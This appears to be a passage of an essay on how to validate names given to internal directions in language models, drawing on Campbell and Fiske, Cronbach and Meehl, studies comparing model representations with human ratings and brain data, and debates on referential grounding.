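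Real measurements often fail in this way. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's character and took a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by the association test. The children's general opinion of a classmate probably influenced all their ratings of that classmate. A language model that scores texts for many emotions could have a similar bias.

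In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) tested the construct validity of directions for six occupations. They asked a model the same questions with and without a prompt that assigned it an occupation, and took the difference in activations as the direction for that occupation. In both models they studied, repeated extractions gave nearly the same direction for each occupation. The directions for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law were also distinct, although the two know much of the same material.

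These results are good evidence of stability, but they all compare activations with other activations. Campbell and Fiske would count most of them as evidence of reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, while validity requires agreement between very different ones. Behaviour was a more independent test. Adding the directions raised the share of fully in-role answers by up to 23 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B but by at most 7 points in Llama-3.1-8B, even though Llama's directions had passed the same earlier tests.

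### How outside anchors become dependent again

An anchor that starts outside the model can still acquire the model's mistakes in several ways. Suppose the informative checker in the first table shares the proposer's mistakes on half of the 200 wrong names. It accepts 80 of those 100 and 20 of the other 100. Wrong names then make up 100 of the 820 accepted names, or 12%, instead of 5%.

An anchor can consist partly of text properties that a language model can easily learn, such as word frequency in Andric's atlas.

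Another source of dependence is the model's training text, which contains a great deal of human judgement. If two measurements are related only through a third, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with it:

corr(M, R) = corr(M, T) × corr(R, T)

Suppose words' positions along a direction and people's ratings of those words each have a correlation of 0.9 with the associations between words in ordinary writing. If nothing else links the positions and the ratings, they will have a correlation of 0.81 with each other, which is the correlation Sofroniew and colleagues found between Claude's main emotion axis and people's ratings of pleasantness. Word associations alone could therefore account for their result. Collecting new ratings after a model's training has ended would prevent the model from memorising them, but it would not remove the associations.

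Finally, a model may choose the names, as GPT-4 did when it classified features for Guo and colleagues, or it may choose the evidence. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to score how well each answer fitted its occupation, built the directions only from answers that scored high enough, and later used the same model to score the steered answers. If its scores favoured a stereotype of how lawyers talk, the directions could pick up the stereotype, and the steered answers could then score highly for reproducing it. People also scored a sample of the answers without seeing the model's scores, which breaks this loop.

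### When ratings and brain data disagree

Two anchors that both come from people, such as ratings and brain recordings, can support different names. In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared human ratings with fMRI recordings of five people who watched 2,180 short emotional videos. They also showed Qwen2-VL, a model that takes video as well as text, three videos at a time and asked which evoked the most different emotion. They used about 7 million of these choices to calculate 30 numbers for each video, so that videos the model treated as similar had similar numbers.

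They did the same for people, using existing ratings of the videos on 34 emotions, such as fear and amusement, and on 14 broader scales, such as pleasantness. They then tested whether videos with similar numbers also produced similar patterns of brain activity. Qwen2-VL's numbers matched activity in brain networks for emotion better than the numbers from people did, even when the researchers combined both sets of human ratings. Qwen2-VL's numbers also matched better than those from Llama 3.1, which had read captions instead of watching the videos.

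Du and colleagues simulated people's odd-one-out choices from their ratings, treating the two videos with the most similar ratings as a pair and the third as the odd one out. They suggest that rating scales distort people's feelings by forcing them into fixed categories, and that choosing the odd one out avoids this. But because the simulated choices came from ratings, the comparison can't distinguish a weakness of rating scales from a difference between people and Qwen2-VL. Du and colleagues acknowledge that collecting real choices from people would be a valuable next step.

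Another, simpler explanation is that some of the match may come from the contents of the scenes. The prompt told Qwen2-VL to describe what was in each video before choosing, while the human ratings recorded only emotional reactions. Brains respond to what people see as well as to how they feel, and Qwen2-VL's advantage extended to parts of the visual cortex, including an area that responds to motion. It would help to repeat the comparison after removing what a purely visual description of the videos can predict.

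A new measure can be better than the human judgement that first supported it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. It turned out to be more consistent than touch. For instance, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later developed a theory of why mercury expands with heat. Qwen2-VL's numbers have much less support, mainly a better match to recordings from five people.

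The right anchor also depends on how the name will be used. People who use an "anxiety" direction to monitor a model will expect it to track what people call anxiety, and ratings are direct evidence of that. Brain data would be more relevant to a claim that the model organises emotions as the brain does. A direction that matched only the brain data could support that claim but mislead people who used it for monitoring.

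### Reference or only correlation?

Even if every anchor agreed, one could still ask whether a direction named "fear" is about fear or only correlates with it. In 1990 Stevan Harnad illustrated a similar problem with a system that tries to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so the system never connects a word to the thing it stands for. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how the vectors inside a language model could be connected to the world, given that the model learns only from text.

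They call this connection referential grounding and distinguish it from other things called grounding, such as a word's relations to other words. Following mainstream theories of representation, they argue that an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, possibly through a long causal chain, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

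Text can satisfy the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. Further training can satisfy the second. If developers train a chatbot to give accurate answers, the training keeps states that carry information about the world because those states make the answers more accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model may be able to refer to things without a camera or a body.

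If they are right, comparing a finished model with brain recordings can't make the model's directions refer to anything, because the recordings had no part in selecting the model's states. The comparison can only provide evidence about what the directions already refer to. This evidence is indirect because the comparison relates the model's activations to the internal states of a person's brain, not to whatever frightened the person.

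Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models can inherit a limited form of reference from human language, but objects to the idea that a single link connects a word to an object. For Rhee, reference depends on a referential profile, which is a pattern of uses, distinctions and corrections. Someone who can refer to Paris can connect it with France and the Louvre, tell it apart from Paris, Texas, and accept correction after calling it the capital of Germany.

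Rhee gives interventions more weight than correlations, because a name that merely correlates with a direction may be one that the researcher imposed afterwards. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in other contexts. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes, but it is not enough to establish a name, because many directions can cause the same behaviour.

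A profile gives researchers more to test. A "Paris" direction should be active on "the city where the Louvre is" but not on "Paris, Texas", and steering with it should change answers about museums as well as capitals. A nomological network would contain predictions like these. By testing them, researchers can find out whether a direction has the connections its name implies, even if the philosophical question stays open.

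### Properties with no human name

In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that some of a model's representations may be "alien". A model learns under very different pressures from a person, so it may track properties that help it predict text but don't correspond to any human concept. If so, human anchors could make researchers overconfident in familiar names.

Suppose a direction tracks how many tokens a word is split into. People have no use for this property, but rare words tend to have more tokens, so the direction would correlate with people's ratings of how unfamiliar words are. It might also predict brain responses to rare words. A researcher who compared it only with human data could reasonably name it "unfamiliar". That name would be wrong for familiar words with many tokens and unfamiliar words with few.

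A human anchor can also prevent researchers from finding such a direction. Someone who starts with axes from brain data and looks for matches in a model will never examine a direction that has no match. Fixed lists of names cause a similar problem. Du and colleagues counted each of their 30 numbers as interpretable if it correlated above 0.1 with any of the 48 human ratings. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variation, so a number could pass this test and still measure mostly something else.

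The objection doesn't apply to all evidence from outside the model. The text that activates a direction, and the changes in output that steering produces, can reveal a property that nobody has a word for. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case in psychology, a personality scale based on psychiatric patients diagnosed with "psychopathic personality". Professional actors, high-school dropouts and hunters who had carelessly shot someone were later found to score highly too. No everyday word covers all these groups, but psychologists who knew the scale could predict which groups would score highly.

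Interpretability researchers could give an unfamiliar direction a neutral label and list which predictions about it held and which failed. The list would be less convenient than a word like "fear", but readers would be less likely to assume that the direction has all the properties of a human emotion.
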